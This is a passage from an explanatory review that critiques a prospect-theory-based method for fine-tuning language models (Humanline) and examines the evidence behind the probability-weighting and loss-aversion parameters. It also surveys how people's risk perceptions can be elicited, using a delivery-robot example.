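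Their abstract presents this last step as proved, but the bound applies to data from any source and does not show which source is closest. The comparison relies on a drawing of the curves and on the premise that ω is a distortion of the current model's probabilities. Even if that premise holds, online data may not be the closest. Suppose the model gives excellent, ordinary and terrible answers with probabilities of 10%, 80% and 10%, and people weight them at about 20%, 60% and 20%, as in the lateness table. Online data would follow the model's probabilities, but an offline collection that happened to contain 20%, 60% and 20% would match the perceived distribution.

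KTO leaves out the weighting because users of a language model, unlike Tversky and Kahneman's subjects, see no probabilities, and this reason also still applies. Liu and colleagues consider it intractable to measure perception over so many possible texts, so they assume that the distortion has the same shape as for money, which they list as a limitation.

### From rejection sampling to clipping

Nobody can sample from ω directly, so Liu and colleagues use rejection sampling, which turns samples from one distribution into samples from another by discarding some of them. Suppose the text comes from the reference model but should follow the trained model's distribution. For each token, the program calculates the ratio π_θ/π_ref and discards the token if the ratio is below M × U, where M is an upper limit on the ratio and U is a random number spread evenly between 0 and 1. The program therefore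 keeps a token more often when its probability under the trained model is higher relative to the reference model.

To imitate perception, Liu and colleagues replace U with a random number B from a Beta(γ, 1) distribution and adjust M to match. The parameter γ is the exponent in Tversky and Kahneman's weighting curve. When γ is 1, there is no distortion and B is spread evenly, like U. Smaller values of γ make low values of B more common.

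One weak point of the derivation is its assumption that the answers more extreme than the one being weighted have negligible total probability. An answer's weight then depends only on its own probability p, and is roughly p^γ when p is small. The original 1979 prospect theory also weighted each outcome by its own probability alone, which the cumulative version later corrected. For a million equally likely answers and γ = 0.61, the weights would add up to about 219 instead of 1.

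The second weak point is that the rule compares π_θ^γ with π_ref^γ, although the text is sampled from the reference model's actual probabilities. If the two models are identical, every token has a ratio of 1 and the same chance of rejection, so the surviving text keeps its original distribution. With γ = 0.61, two tokens with probabilities of 90% and 10% should come out at about 79% and 21%, but the rule leaves them at 90% and 10%. This matters because the practical method keeps the two models almost identical.

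The next step connects the rule to clipping, a feature of PPO and of its simplified version GRPO. In GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to each prompt. Training then makes the tokens in better-than-average answers more likely and those in the others less likely. Clipping limits each change by setting a range for the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. If the range is 0.8 to 1.2, a token in a better-than-average answer stops contributing to the update once it is 20% more likely than under the earlier model. PPO introduced clipping to keep training stable.

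Liu and colleagues prove that the clipped part of these objectives is a special case of their sampling rule. They first generalize the rule by allowing any Beta distribution for the threshold and adding a second threshold that rejects tokens with very high ratios. As both parameters of each Beta distribution grow without limit, the thresholds stop varying, and the rule keeps only tokens whose ratio lies between two fixed numbers.

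The theorem doesn't show that clipping reflects human perception, because its proof never uses the shape of the human weighting curve and would work even if everyone perceived probabilities perfectly. The general rule covers both clipping and the perceptual rule, but clipping is not a special case of the perceptual rule. The perceptual rule requires a Beta distribution whose first parameter is at most 1 and whose second is exactly 1. With γ = 0.61, the threshold B varies widely, with an average of 0.38 and a standard deviation of 0.30. Clipping requires both parameters to be infinite.

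Clipping seems to have the opposite effect to Tversky and Kahneman's curve. The curve gives extra weight to extreme outcomes, which here are extreme log-ratios, but clipping removes the influence of tokens whose ratio has become extreme.

### The recipe and its results

Liu and colleagues turn the theory into two changes that work with DPO, KTO or GRPO, and call the result a humanline variant.

1. Every k steps, the program copies the trained model into the reference model, using the version from just before the current update. The reference model therefore stays slightly behind.
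2. Before calculating the loss, the program limits every token's log-ratio to between −1.5 and 1.5, which means a ratio between 0.22 and 4.48. GRPO then clips a second time with its own narrower range.

Neither change includes a parameter of human perception. The KTO researchers had already used a similar range, 0.25 to 4, in an offline version of PPO. They chose it because it worked best once they froze the reference model to stabilize training.

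The first experiment trained Llama3-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion parameters, to follow instructions. A separate reward model scored the training answers. GPT-4.1 then compared the trained model's answers with those of GPT-4-Turbo on a standard test, AlpacaEval 2. The table gives win rates in percent, corrected for answer length, with uncorrected rates in brackets.

| Method | Offline | Offline with humanline | Online |
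|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | 17.4 (14.1) | 22.2 (14.7) | 22.5 (19.5) |
| DPO | 18.1 (16.1) | 24.8 (20.2) | 25.0 (23.0) |
| GRPO | 15.5 (12.6) | 25.2 (18.1) | 25.1 (18.8) |

After win rates are corrected for answer length, online training has 1.3 to 1.6 times the win rate of offline training, and the humanline variants close practically the whole gap. GRPO with the humanline recipe also ran more than six times faster than online GRPO. On uncorrected win rates, the recipe closes about 89% of the gap for GRPO, 59% for DPO and only 11% for KTO. Part of the difference for KTO may come from length, because its humanline answers were about a fifth shorter than its online ones. The corrected figures are the better guide to quality because judges tend to favour long answers, but the match with online training depends on the correction.

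The source of the offline data mattered too. Humanline DPO with Gemma2-27B-Instruct, a larger model, reached a corrected win rate of 67.5% on answers written by Gemma2-9B-Instruct, against 66.5% for online DPO. It reached only 56.3% on answers written by Llama3-8B-Instruct. Liu and colleagues found that offline data works well if the reference model assigns it a fairly high probability before training.

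In the second experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems, and a program checked each solution's format and correctness. Online GRPO collected new solutions at every step. When the researchers instead collected 64 times as many solutions every 64 steps, ordinary GRPO became significantly worse, although the total amount of data was the same. Humanline GRPO caught up with online training within 1,000 steps. After 1,600 steps, both solved 59.3% (±1.9 points) of the test problems at the first attempt.

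### Perception or ordinary optimization?

These results show that the recipe can make cheap training data more useful. They provide little evidence about why, because neither experiment measured anyone's perception. In the first, one model scored the training answers and another judged the results. In the second, a program checked the solutions.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that human utility seems irrelevant to mathematical correctness, but they suggest that perceptual biases may still help because reasoning is expressed in language, a human abstraction. However, the program that checks solutions uses no reference point or probability weighting, and a correct solution earns the same reward however people perceive the model's probabilities. Any explanation of both experiments must therefore include something besides a reader's perception. Perception could still contribute to the gains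 on instructions, but the comparison with online training doesn't estimate its effect separately.

The researchers also removed each part of the recipe in turn. Updating the reference model accounted for most of the improvement on instructions, and without it the results were as poor as in ordinary offline training. Clipping was needed only to close the rest of the gap, yet it is the part that the theorem connects to probability weighting. The argument for updating the reference model is instead that the standard for judging the model changes as the model improves.

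The shape of the loss offers a simpler explanation of why updating the reference model helps. If the reference model is frozen, an answer that the model has already made much more likely moves far up the logistic curve, where it has little influence on training. At the β of 0.25 that Liu and colleagues used for KTO, an answer 12 units above the reference point has less than a fifth of its original influence. Updating the reference model brings the log-ratio back towards zero, so the answer keeps influencing the model. Updating can also make training less stable. Liu and colleagues found that on mathematics, updating at every step caused the reward to collapse, while updating every 12 to 24 steps worked well. The perceptual theory doesn't explain this difference between tasks.

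Liu and colleagues presented the work at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, in 2026. No independent replication or direct critique seems to have appeared by that October. The closest evidence comes from studies of stale data, meaning answers written by an earlier version of the model.

*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) isolates the effect of clipping by training a model with about a billion parameters on GSM8K, using each batch of answers for 32 successive updates. Two methods with clipping reached 52% to 54% accuracy, about the same as training on fresh answers (52.6%), while two methods without it reached 46% to 49%. The exact differences are uncertain because each method was run only twice, but clipping clearly helped on a task where no person judged the answers.

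*BAPO* (2025) found that stale data made ordinary GRPO less stable and quickly reduced the variety of the model's answers. It addresses this with a clipping range that adapts during training. *Enhancing Reasoning for Diffusion LLMs via Distribution Matching Policy Optimization* (2025) reports stable training with 24 updates on the same answers, for models that do not write strictly from left to right. It attributes this stability to a weight that, unlike the ratio in GRPO, doesn't depend on the current model and so cannot drift as training continues.

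SIS, a method from *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026), is closer to Humanline's rejection sampling. It tests which tokens from an older model still count as samples from the current one. It improved GRPO and two related methods at every level of staleness tested, from 4 to 16 updates per batch. SIS targets the current model's actual distribution, without human distortion, so selecting tokens can help without imitating perception.

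Collecting data 64 times less often is also not unusual. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) describes a version of GRPO whose performance stayed stable when it collected new answers only every 512 to 2,048 updates, but worsened when it used a single collection for all 4,096 updates. The models and tasks differ from Humanline's, so these results can't be used to rank the two methods.

None of these studies rules out a perceptual effect. A more direct test would use the random threshold B and change only γ, comparing a human value such as 0.61 with γ = 1. If perception matters, the human value should do better when people judge the answers and make little difference when a program checks mathematics. Liu and colleagues compared random thresholds, which are closer to the perceptual theory, with fixed clipping limits. The fixed limits performed at least as well and were more stable.

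## Do people distort outcomes and probabilities as these models assume?

The value of 0.61 for γ, which many machine-learning papers reuse, comes from an experiment with 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford. In 1992, Tversky and Kahneman recruited 12 men and 13 women with no special training in decision theory. Each received $25 for three one-hour sessions regardless of their choices, so no one won or lost the money in the gambles.

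### Where 0.88, 2.25, 0.61 and 0.69 come from

The subjects compared sure amounts with 56 two-outcome gambles, half involving gains and half involving losses. The screen showed each gamble's average payoff as well as its probabilities. From the choices, Tversky and Kahneman worked out the sure amount each subject considered as good as each gamble. For a 10% chance of winning $50, the median amount was $9, although the average payoff is $5. For a 90% chance, it was $37, although the average payoff is $45.

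They then fitted CPT to each subject separately. The published exponent (0.88), loss-aversion factor (2.25) and values of γ (0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses) are the medians of these fits. They meant these numbers only as a compact description of their data. They put more trust in the qualitative patterns, because fitting the theory with fixed formulas tests the formulas as well as the theory.

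The loss-aversion factor has the least data behind it. It multiplies all losses equally, so it cancels out when someone compares a gamble over losses with a sure loss. Only six extra problems, which mixed gains with losses, could reveal it. In four of them, subjects faced an even chance of losing a fixed amount or winning a larger one, and the researchers varied the gain to find when the bet became acceptable. The last column of the table shows the result of applying the published parameters to the same bets.

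| Possible loss | Median gain required | Gain predicted by the published parameters |
|---|---|---|
| $25 | $61 | $69 |
| $50 | $101 | $137 |
| $100 | $202 | $274 |
| $150 | $280 | $411 |

The prediction is too high in every row and in the other two mixed problems. With the other parameters unchanged, a factor of about 1.7 would reproduce the answers for $50 and $100. Tversky and Kahneman reported that fitting the median answers gave essentially the same parameters, so using medians doesn't explain the gap. A designer who copies all four numbers therefore gives an agent more loss aversion than the median subject showed.

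The delivery robot's 1% chance of a collision is a harder case. If a customer expects a normal fast trip, her reference point is a return of 10, so the slow route is a sure loss of 3 and the fast route is a 1% chance of losing 200. The median subject considered a 1% chance of losing $200 as bad as a sure loss of $3. A customer who felt the same about points would be indifferent between the two routes. The published parameters predict an equivalent sure loss of about $5, which would make her prefer the slow route.

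Other answers at 1% show how uncertain this is. The median for a 1% chance of losing $400 was $14, more than four times the median for a 1% chance of losing $200. A 1% chance of winning $200 was worth $10, and a 1% chance of winning $400 was worth only $12. If people take the dollar amounts at face value, these four answers imply decision weights between 1.5% and 5% for the same probability. This is one reason to rely on Tversky and Kahneman's curve only between 5% and 95%, the range for which they endorsed it.

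They defended the flat payment by noting that subjects in earlier studies answered much the same way whether or not their pay depended on their choices. They also used real money in one of their own tests. They asked 98 Stanford students to choose between bets on a football game and paid one in ten of them based on one of their choices. In the first problem, both options paid $10 if Stanford didn't win. The safe option also paid $10 if Stanford won, while the risky one paid $30 for a narrow win and nothing for a wide one. The safe option was chosen by 64% of the students. In the second problem, neither option paid anything if Stanford didn't win, and only 34% chose the safe one. Expected utility implies the two shares should be equal, because the change affected both options in the same way.

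### Differences between people

The full fourfold pattern appeared in 22 of the 25 subjects in the main experiment. All 25 mostly avoided risk for likely gains and sought it for likely losses. The other three took risks with unlikely losses, where most people avoid risk. A rare collision is an unlikely loss, so a weighting curve that makes the robot more careful would misrepresent customers like these three.

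Individual answers were also noisy. When subjects evaluated the same gamble again in a later session, the two sets of answers had an average correlation of only 0.55. Subjects who were cautious in one kind of gamble were not reliably cautious in another. For example, answers about likely and unlikely losses had an average correlation of 0.06. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that there is no general trait of risk aversion, so a designer can't describe a customer with a single number for caution.

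In 1999, Richard Gonzalez and George Wu estimated a separate probability weighting curve for each of ten people. The curves differed in how strongly they bent and in how high they lay overall. A strongly bent curve means that a person hardly distinguishes between middling probabilities, while a high curve for gains means that the person finds gambles attractive in general. Tversky and Kahneman's weighting formula has only one parameter, so it can't vary bend and height separately.

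In 2010, Adrian Bruhin, Helga Fehr-Duda and Thomas Epper sorted subjects from experiments in Zurich and Beijing into types. About 80% distorted probabilities substantially, and about 20% came close to maximizing the average payoff. If those shares hold among the robot's customers, a single median curve would wrongly attribute a distortion to roughly one in five of them.

### The replication in 19 countries

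The original theory also came from small samples. For *Prospect Theory* (1979), between 64 and 141 students and university staff answered each question. Kahneman and Tversky asked them to imagine facing each choice. In one problem, the prize was 1,000 Israeli pounds, about a third of a typical family's monthly income.

Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, gave 17 of the 20 questions from the original 1979 study to 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages. They changed only the currencies and amounts. When they combined the countries' data, 94% of the questions and 12 of the 13 comparisons between questions gave the original result. However, 77% of the effects measured in individual countries were smaller than in 1979.

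Ruggeri and colleagues also report that prospect theory could account for 91% of people's pairs of answers, against 44% for expected utility. But random answers would fit prospect theory 75% of the time. Each comparison involves two questions with two options each, and of the four possible combinations, expected utility allows two and prospect theory allows those two plus a third. The share of pairs that only prospect theory allows is a better measure. It was 47%, compared with the 25% that random answers would give.

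The least stable result was the reversal of preferences between gains and losses, which matters for agents that minimize costs. Three of the comparisons that tested it replicated in only 84%, 63% and 16% of countries, while every other comparison in the study replicated in all of them. In the weakest one, people were evenly split about the gains and about the losses, so there was no clear preference to reverse.

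The replication supports the main patterns of choice, but it doesn't validate the formulas that machine-learning researchers use. Its questions predate cumulative prospect theory, and it didn't estimate individual weighting curves or loss-aversion factors.

### Odds learned from experience

Most of these experiments showed people the probabilities in writing, but a customer who watches a robot cross a square has to learn them from what happens.

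Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron, Elke Weber and Ido Erev compared the two situations in 2004. One group read descriptions of the options, while the other pressed buttons to draw sample outcomes, as often as they liked, before making a choice that counted. One problem offered a sure 3 or an 80% chance of 4. Only 36% of those who read the description took the gamble, compared with 88% of those who had sampled. Those who read the description chose as if the rare outcome, a 20% chance of nothing, mattered a lot, while those who had sampled chose as if it hardly mattered.

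Small samples explain much of this difference. Someone who draws ten times from an option with a 10% chance of a bad outcome has a 35% chance of never seeing it, a 39% chance of seeing it once and a 26% chance of seeing it more than once, so more people see it too rarely than too often. The effect is stronger for rarer events. A customer who watches the robot make 20 trips across the square has an 82% chance of seeing no collision.

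Such a customer may have a false belief about the probability rather than a low decision weight. Dirk Wulff and colleagues confirmed the gap in a 2018 meta-analysis of many such experiments and found that it is larger when one option is safe. Small samples accounted for much of the gap, but not all of it.

Designers usually apply a curve from described gambles to the objective distribution. With the polynomial curve (a = 0.5, b = 0.3), the collision gets a weight of 2.4%. A customer who has read the accident statistics might weight it similarly, but one who has only watched the robot may give it almost no weight. The same measure would then make the robot much more cautious than that customer would be.

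### Does an outcome's rank affect its weight?

CPT differs from the 1979 theory mainly because an outcome's weight depends on its rank. Tversky and Kahneman's 56 gambles couldn't test this because they all had only two outcomes. For such gambles, the two versions of the theory make the same predictions, except that CPT allows separate weighting curves for gains and losses.

Douglas Bernheim and Charles Sprenger published a direct test in 2020 using gambles with three prizes. Suppose a gamble offers a 40% chance of winning X, a 30% chance of Y and a 30% chance of Z, where Y is larger than Z. The experimenter adds $1 to Y and asks participants what reduction in Z would leave the gamble exactly as attractive as before.

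If X is the largest prize, Tversky and Kahneman's curve for gains gives Y a weight of 0.16 and Z a weight of 0.47, so the answer should be about 35 cents. If X is between Y and Z, Y is the best prize and its weight rises to 0.32, while Z's weight stays the same, so the answer should be about 68 cents. These figures leave out the small effect of the outcome-value function. The answer nearly doubles, although the probabilities and the starting amounts of Y and Z are unchanged.

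Bernheim and Sprenger found almost no such change. Their subjects' weights did respond nonlinearly when the probabilities changed, so a lack of probability distortion doesn't explain the result. The older theory did no better, because the subjects didn't make the dominated choices it predicts. Bernheim and Sprenger suggested that people dislike complicated gambles. Defenders of CPT, including the economist Peter Wakker, replied that the unfamiliar task may have led subjects to answer with a simple rule, and that earlier tests had given rank dependence more support.

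The cumulative method still never ranks a plainly worse option higher, which is a mathematical advantage but not evidence that people weight outcomes by rank. Whether they do matters more for reinforcement learning than for most laboratory gambles, because a policy can produce hundreds of different returns.

### The same pattern without risk

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, asked whether these distortions require risk. He described each gamble as 100 boxes containing money. In the lottery version, a subject received the contents of one box opened at random. In the riskless version, which he called a mirror, the subject received the average amount in the 100 boxes. If 90 boxes contain $25 and the rest are empty, the mirror pays $22.50.

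In the main experiment, 184 online participants evaluated lottery and mirror versions of 12 gambles, and one in five was paid according to one of their choices. On average, they valued the mirror with 90 full boxes at less than $22.50 and the mirror with 10 full boxes at more than $2.50, as they did with the lotteries. The fourfold pattern was about 97% as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries, and loss aversion was about 80% as strong. Participants who deviated more in one version tended to deviate more in the other (correlation 0.62). Only 14% showed the pattern in lotteries but not in mirrors.

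Oprea concluded that much of what researchers call probability weighting and loss aversion comes from the difficulty of combining many amounts into one value. He also found that changing the method of asking for valuations changed the answers about four times as much as removing the risk did, which supports the view that the answers depend on the task.

Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu reanalyzed his data in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity Comment* (2025). They found that 75% of the participants made at least one mistake on the comprehension questions. In a post on Data Colada, a blog about research methods, Simonsohn added that 21% gave incoherent valuations, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments. Among the quarter who made no comprehension mistakes, the median valuation of the mirrors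 was at or near the correct amount, while the lotteries still showed the fourfold pattern.

Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answered that the questions were meant to teach the task, and that mistakes became much rarer as participants worked through them. He also showed that the result depends on using medians. Among participants who made no mistakes, the mean valuation of the mirrors still deviated in the direction prospect theory predicts, as did about 75% of individual valuations that deviated at all. Their valuations of lotteries and mirrors were about as strongly correlated as in the full sample.

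These findings are compatible, since the typical careful participant priced the mirrors correctly and many others made errors that mostly went one way. But the direction of the errors is weak evidence of a shared psychological cause. On a scale from $0 to $25, almost every wrong answer is too high when the right answer is $2.50 and too low when it is $22.50. Carelessness can also produce the correlation, because someone who answers carelessly about lotteries probably does so about mirrors too.

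Experiments with simpler choices between two options have given conflicting results. According to Simonsohn, Wu found that people's choices differed greatly between lotteries and mirrors. Oprea cites an experiment by Ferdinand Vieider in which the choices were nearly identical.

A much larger study favours the critics. Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, analyzed more than 74,000 decisions by over 4,000 people. They looked for two patterns in risky and riskless versions of the same tasks. One was the refusal of favourable bets with small stakes. The other was the common ratio effect, in which people prefer a sure reward to a likely larger one but reverse their preference when both probabilities shrink by the same factor. (The polynomial curve produced this reversal in the example of the robot's extra parcel.)

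Both patterns were strong in the risky tasks. In the riskless tasks, they became much weaker when the researchers left out people who had mistaken the tasks for gambles, or made it clearer that there was no risk. This suggests that confusion caused much of the similarity between the results of the risky and riskless tasks. The study leaves the question open for rare losses, because neither pattern is the overweighting of unlikely outcomes that Oprea tested.

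In *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, Wakker (2025) accepts that the same distortions can appear without risk, but thinks these parallels support probability weighting and loss aversion. His reasons are that Kahneman and Tversky based their theory on general principles of perception, such as people's greater sensitivity to changes in brightness or temperature than to absolute levels, and that they wrote that departures from expected utility lead to "normatively unacceptable consequences". In *Reply to Data Colada*, Oprea wrote that it is "not quite right" to say that his paper rejects prospect theory, which has always been a descriptive theory.

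The dispute is mostly about why people show the pattern. A designer who only wants to predict choices between described gambles doesn't need to know the reason. The reason matters more if the agent will work in a setting where people face a different kind of difficulty, or none.

### Noise that looks like a weighting curve

Careless answers can produce a weighting curve like those usually estimated from people's choices, even if nobody distorts probabilities. Suppose three quarters of participants value a chance of winning $25 at its average payoff, and the rest pick an amount at random between $0 and $25. The mean valuation of a 10% chance is 0.75 × $2.50 + 0.25 × $12.50 = $5, which implies a decision weight of 20%. For a 90% chance the mean is $20, which implies a weight of 80%. The polynomial curve with b = 0.3 gives almost exactly the same weights.

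Tversky and Kahneman reported medians, so a minority of careless people can't explain their results in this way. In the example, the median valuations would still be $2.50 and $22.50. But the medians would move if everyone's answers drifted towards the middle.

Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber proposed a mechanism of this kind in 2023. A person who isn't sure how much a gamble is worth may mix her own calculation with a default near the middle of the range. If the default is 50% and gets a quarter of the weight, she treats 10% as 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 50% = 20%. Enke and Graeber found that people who said they were less certain of their valuations responded less to changes in the probabilities.

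With a fixed default, the account fits poorly near the ends of the scale. The same formula turns 1% into about 13%, whereas the 1992 medians imply between 1.5% and 5%. For the account to fit there, people would have to be less uncertain about very small probabilities. This is plausible, since it is easy to see that a 1% chance of $200 isn't worth much.

Bernheim and colleagues found a more serious problem with using people's confidence to measure noise. People with low confidence responded less to changes in the amounts and probabilities in riskless tasks, as the theory predicts, but responded more in risky tasks. Some people also reported low confidence because they were unsure whether the gamble would turn out well, and others because they liked both options about equally. Neither group had necessarily made an error.

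A designer building an agent can estimate a person's weighting curve once and reuse it if the curve is stable. If the distortion comes from noise instead, it depends on how hard the question is, so a curve estimated from difficult questions would exaggerate the distortion that the same person shows when a choice is easy.

### Dread and unfamiliarity

Psychologists who study hazards use the word "risk" more broadly than researchers who study gambles. In work that Paul Slovic summarized in 1987, people rated the riskiness of technologies and activities such as nuclear power and X-rays. Their ratings were closely related to two groups of characteristics. One, which Slovic called dread, included a lack of control, fatal consequences and the potential for catastrophe. The other, unfamiliarity, included being new, being unobservable and causing harm only after a delay.

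A law-invariant measure can represent some of this. Catastrophic potential appears in the distribution of outcomes as a small chance of a very large loss, and a weighting curve can give that loss more weight. Control and familiarity don't appear in the distribution. Suppose one robot hits people only when they step in front of it without looking, and another hits people equally often because of a fault that nobody understands. If the designers subtract 200 for every collision, the two robots have the same return distribution. Every risk measure in the earlier tables then gives them the same score, although many people would probably find the second robot more frightening.

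The designer can deal with this by subtracting more reward for collisions caused by unexplained faults. The two return distributions then differ, so a law-invariant measure can rank them differently. But the information about dread comes from the rewards, not the weighting curve, so she has to know in advance which features of an accident people care about.

### Losses that are not money

Almost all the numbers above come from gambles over money. Tversky and Kahneman restricted their discussion to monetary outcomes "for simplicity", although the theory allows other kinds. As Wakker points out, the 1979 article extended the idea of a reference point to health and prestige. It also cited evidence about non-monetary gains and losses to support the shape of the outcome-value function. If distortions come from general principles of perception, the same shapes should appear in other areas, though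 not necessarily with the same parameters.

If people distort outcomes and probabilities mainly because the arithmetic is difficult, even the shapes of those distortions may not carry over to decisions made without arithmetic. A pedestrian deciding whether to step in front of a robot doesn't multiply payoffs by probabilities. She may judge the danger from the robot's speed or from what happened last time.

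The applications described so far offer little evidence either way. Suresh and colleagues' comparison of paths through a grocery store couldn't have favoured another model over CPT, and Prashanth and colleagues took a loss-aversion factor estimated for money and applied it to traffic delays.

Classification errors resemble the outcomes in the original experiments even less. Someone who uses a face-recognition system sees only whether it is right or wrong, not the loss used in training. To find out how people weight such errors, researchers would have to describe them in terms people understand, such as the number of travellers wrongly rejected at an airport gate.

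Injuries also pose a problem because they have no natural unit. Before a designer can apply an exponent of 0.88 or a loss-aversion factor of 2.25 to a collision, someone has to turn the collision into a number such as −200. That person may already make the number more negative because collisions are frightening, or because she dislikes losses more than she likes gains. If so, a designer who then applies a loss-aversion factor and a probability-weighting curve estimated from choices about money counts the same concern twice.

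## How can people's perceptions of risk be elicited?

A designer who wants a weighting curve and an outcome-value function for her own customers has to collect the data herself, which she can do in five main ways.

| Method | What people do | What it recovers | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalents | Find the sure outcome that matches a gamble | Outcome values and decision weights combined | The right formulas for both curves |
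| Trade-off method | Adjust one outcome until two gambles match | Outcome values, then decision weights | Consistent answers, outcomes that keep their rank |
| Ratings | Say how risky a situation feels | An ordering of situations | A scale that people use in the same way |
| Comparisons | Choose between two uncertain behaviours | Rewards and CPT parameters together | The right model of choice and of its noise |
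| Demonstrations | Carry out the task | Rewards and a risk measure together | Behaviour that is nearly optimal under some measure in a chosen family |

None of these methods directly measures a person's beliefs about the odds. To check for a false belief, the designer can ask the customer separately how many collisions she expects in 1,000 trips.

### Certainty equivalents

A certainty equivalent is the sure outcome that a person values the same as a gamble. Experimenters often infer it from a list of choices instead of asking for it directly. In Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 experiment, the computer showed each gamble beside seven sure amounts, and the subject chose between the gamble and each amount. It then showed seven more amounts around the point where the subject's choice had switched. The certainty equivalent was the midpoint between the lowest amount the subject accepted and the highest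 amount she rejected. Each subject made 14 choices for each of 56 gambles, or 784 choices in total.

Suppose the delivery robot's operator wants to know which certain delay is as bad as a 10% chance of a 60-minute delay. The customer settles on 9 minutes, although the average delay is only 6. If L is the subjective loss from a delay, her answer means that

w(0.1) × L(60) = L(9).

If every minute counts equally, w(0.1) is 9/60, or 15%. If L follows Tversky and Kahneman's exponent of 0.88, w(0.1) is 0.15^0.88, or about 19%. For a customer who minds long delays disproportionately, with an exponent of 1.2, w(0.1) is about 10%, which is almost no distortion.

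A single answer therefore can't separate the two curves. Researchers instead vary both the probabilities and the outcomes, then fit the two curves together. The estimates still depend on the formulas they choose, and a wrong formula for one curve can distort the estimate of the other.

To give answers real consequences, experimenters can use a payment rule that Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak proposed in 1964. The participant states the lowest price at which she would sell the gamble, the computer draws a random offer, and she sells if the offer is at least that high. Someone who maximizes expected utility does best by stating her true lowest price. Edi Karni and Zvi Safra showed in 1987 that this may not hold for people who weight probabilities, because the random offer turns the whole task into a larger gamble. Questions about injuries have to remain hypothetical, because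 experimenters cannot subject participants to a real collision.

### The trade-off method

In 1996, Peter Wakker and Daniel Deneffe proposed a way to measure outcome values without knowing the decision weights. The person compares two gambles with the same probabilities and adjusts one outcome until they match. For the robot's customer, the procedure could go like this:

1. Route A is 30 minutes late on half of all days and 10 minutes late on the others. Route B is only 5 minutes late on its better days. The customer says how late it could be on its worse days for the two routes to be equally bad, and answers 36 minutes.
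2. The designer replaces the 30 minutes on route A with 36 and repeats the question. The customer answers 43 minutes.

If w is the decision weight of the worse half, the first answer means that

w × L(36) + (1 − w) × L(5) = w × L(30) + (1 − w) × L(10),

which rearranges to

w × [L(36) − L(30)] = (1 − w) × [L(10) − L(5)].

The second answer gives an equation with the same right-hand side, but with L(43) − L(36) in the brackets on the left. So L(36) − L(30) = L(43) − L(36), whatever w is. For this customer, going from 30 to 36 minutes is as bad as going from 36 to 43, so extra minutes bother her slightly less when the parcel is already very late.

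In 2000, Mohammed Abdellaoui extended the method to decision weights, so both the subjective loss curve and the weighting curve can be measured without assuming a formula for either. The designer asks the customer what chance of a 43-minute delay, with a 30-minute delay otherwise, would be as bad as a certain 36-minute delay. Delays of 30, 36 and 43 minutes are equally spaced in subjective loss for this customer, so that chance must have a decision weight of 50%. If the customer answers 55%, then w(0.55) = 0.5.

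The cancellation works only if the outcomes keep their rank and stay on the same side of the reference point. The main practical weakness is that each question uses the previous answer. If the customer had carelessly said 38 instead of 36, every later delay would have shifted. In paid experiments with gains, a participant who notices this can also inflate an early answer so that the later gambles pay more.

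### Ratings of perceived risk

A simpler approach is to ask people how risky something feels. Xiaolin He, Jork Stapel, Meng Wang and Riender Happee did this in a 2022 driving simulator study. Twenty-five people supervised an automated car on a motorway while other vehicles merged in front of it or braked hard. After each event, they said aloud how risky it had felt and how much they trusted the automation. They also gave a continuous rating during the drive, which closely matched their spoken ratings.

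The movement of nearby vehicles relative to the car explained most of the variation in perceived risk. Experienced drivers were less sensitive to risk, and women perceived more of it than men, but these effects were modest. Participants' braking was also a good sign of high perceived risk.

Ratings of perceived risk are quick to collect and don't require anyone to know the probabilities of the outcomes. They can also reflect dread and unfamiliarity, which law-invariant measures leave out. If pedestrians give the same rating to a robot that passes slowly at one metre and to one that passes quickly at two metres, a planner can treat the two manoeuvres as equally frightening.

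Risk ratings are attractive because they are simple, but a rating of 6 doesn't mean twice the risk of a 3, and two people may use the scale differently. A high rating could mean that someone thinks a crash is likely, thinks it would be severe, or dislikes having no control. To obtain a weighting curve from ratings, an experimenter would have to state the probability and severity of each event and vary them separately, which would lose much of that simplicity.

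### Comparisons of uncertain behaviours

Many reward models learn from comparisons. In Paul Christiano and colleagues' well-known 2017 method, people watch two short clips of an agent's behaviour and choose the better one. Schweizer and Geyer-Schulz (2023), in *Evaluating the Risk Alignment of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested this method in small grid worlds. They warn that such preference data may contain no information about risk because of how the queries are structured.

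This can happen with the delivery robot. Each clip of the fast route either includes a collision or doesn't. The customer prefers a fast trip without a collision to a slow trip, and a slow trip to a fast one with a collision. She would give these answers whether she weights a 1% chance as 1% or as 5%, because each clip shows a single, certain outcome.

Tung and colleagues had their simulated users compare whole outcome distributions instead. Their robot moved among simulated pedestrians in corridors, intersections, doorways and open spaces, and could take seven actions, such as slowing down or turning left. They simulated each action 50 times in each scene and used the 50 runs as the action's outcome distribution. For each run, they recorded the robot's distance from pedestrians, how far it made them change course, its progress, the smoothness of its path and the number of collisions.

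The simulated users chose between actions according to the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of noisy choice:

P(choose A over B) = σ(β × [V(A) − V(B)]).

Here σ is the logistic curve, V is the score of an action, and β determines how reliably the user picks the action with the higher score. Tung and colleagues used either the expected reward or the CPT value as V.

Suppose β is 1 and the robot's customer uses the polynomial curve, scoring the fast route at 5.3 and the slow route at 7. She then chooses the slow route about 85% of the time. A learner that assumes undistorted probabilities can match this by lowering the return of a collision from −190 to about −460. But that correction works only for a 1% risk. The customer would score a route with an even chance of collision at −90, while the learner would predict −225.

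In the simulation, some users maximized expected reward and others followed CPT with one of two risk profiles. One profile used Tversky and Kahneman's parameters, and the other was more extreme, with a loss-aversion factor of 3, exponents of 0.8 and weighting parameters of 0.5. The expected-utility learner estimated only how much each of the five features mattered to the user, while the CPT learner estimated these weights and the CPT parameters together.

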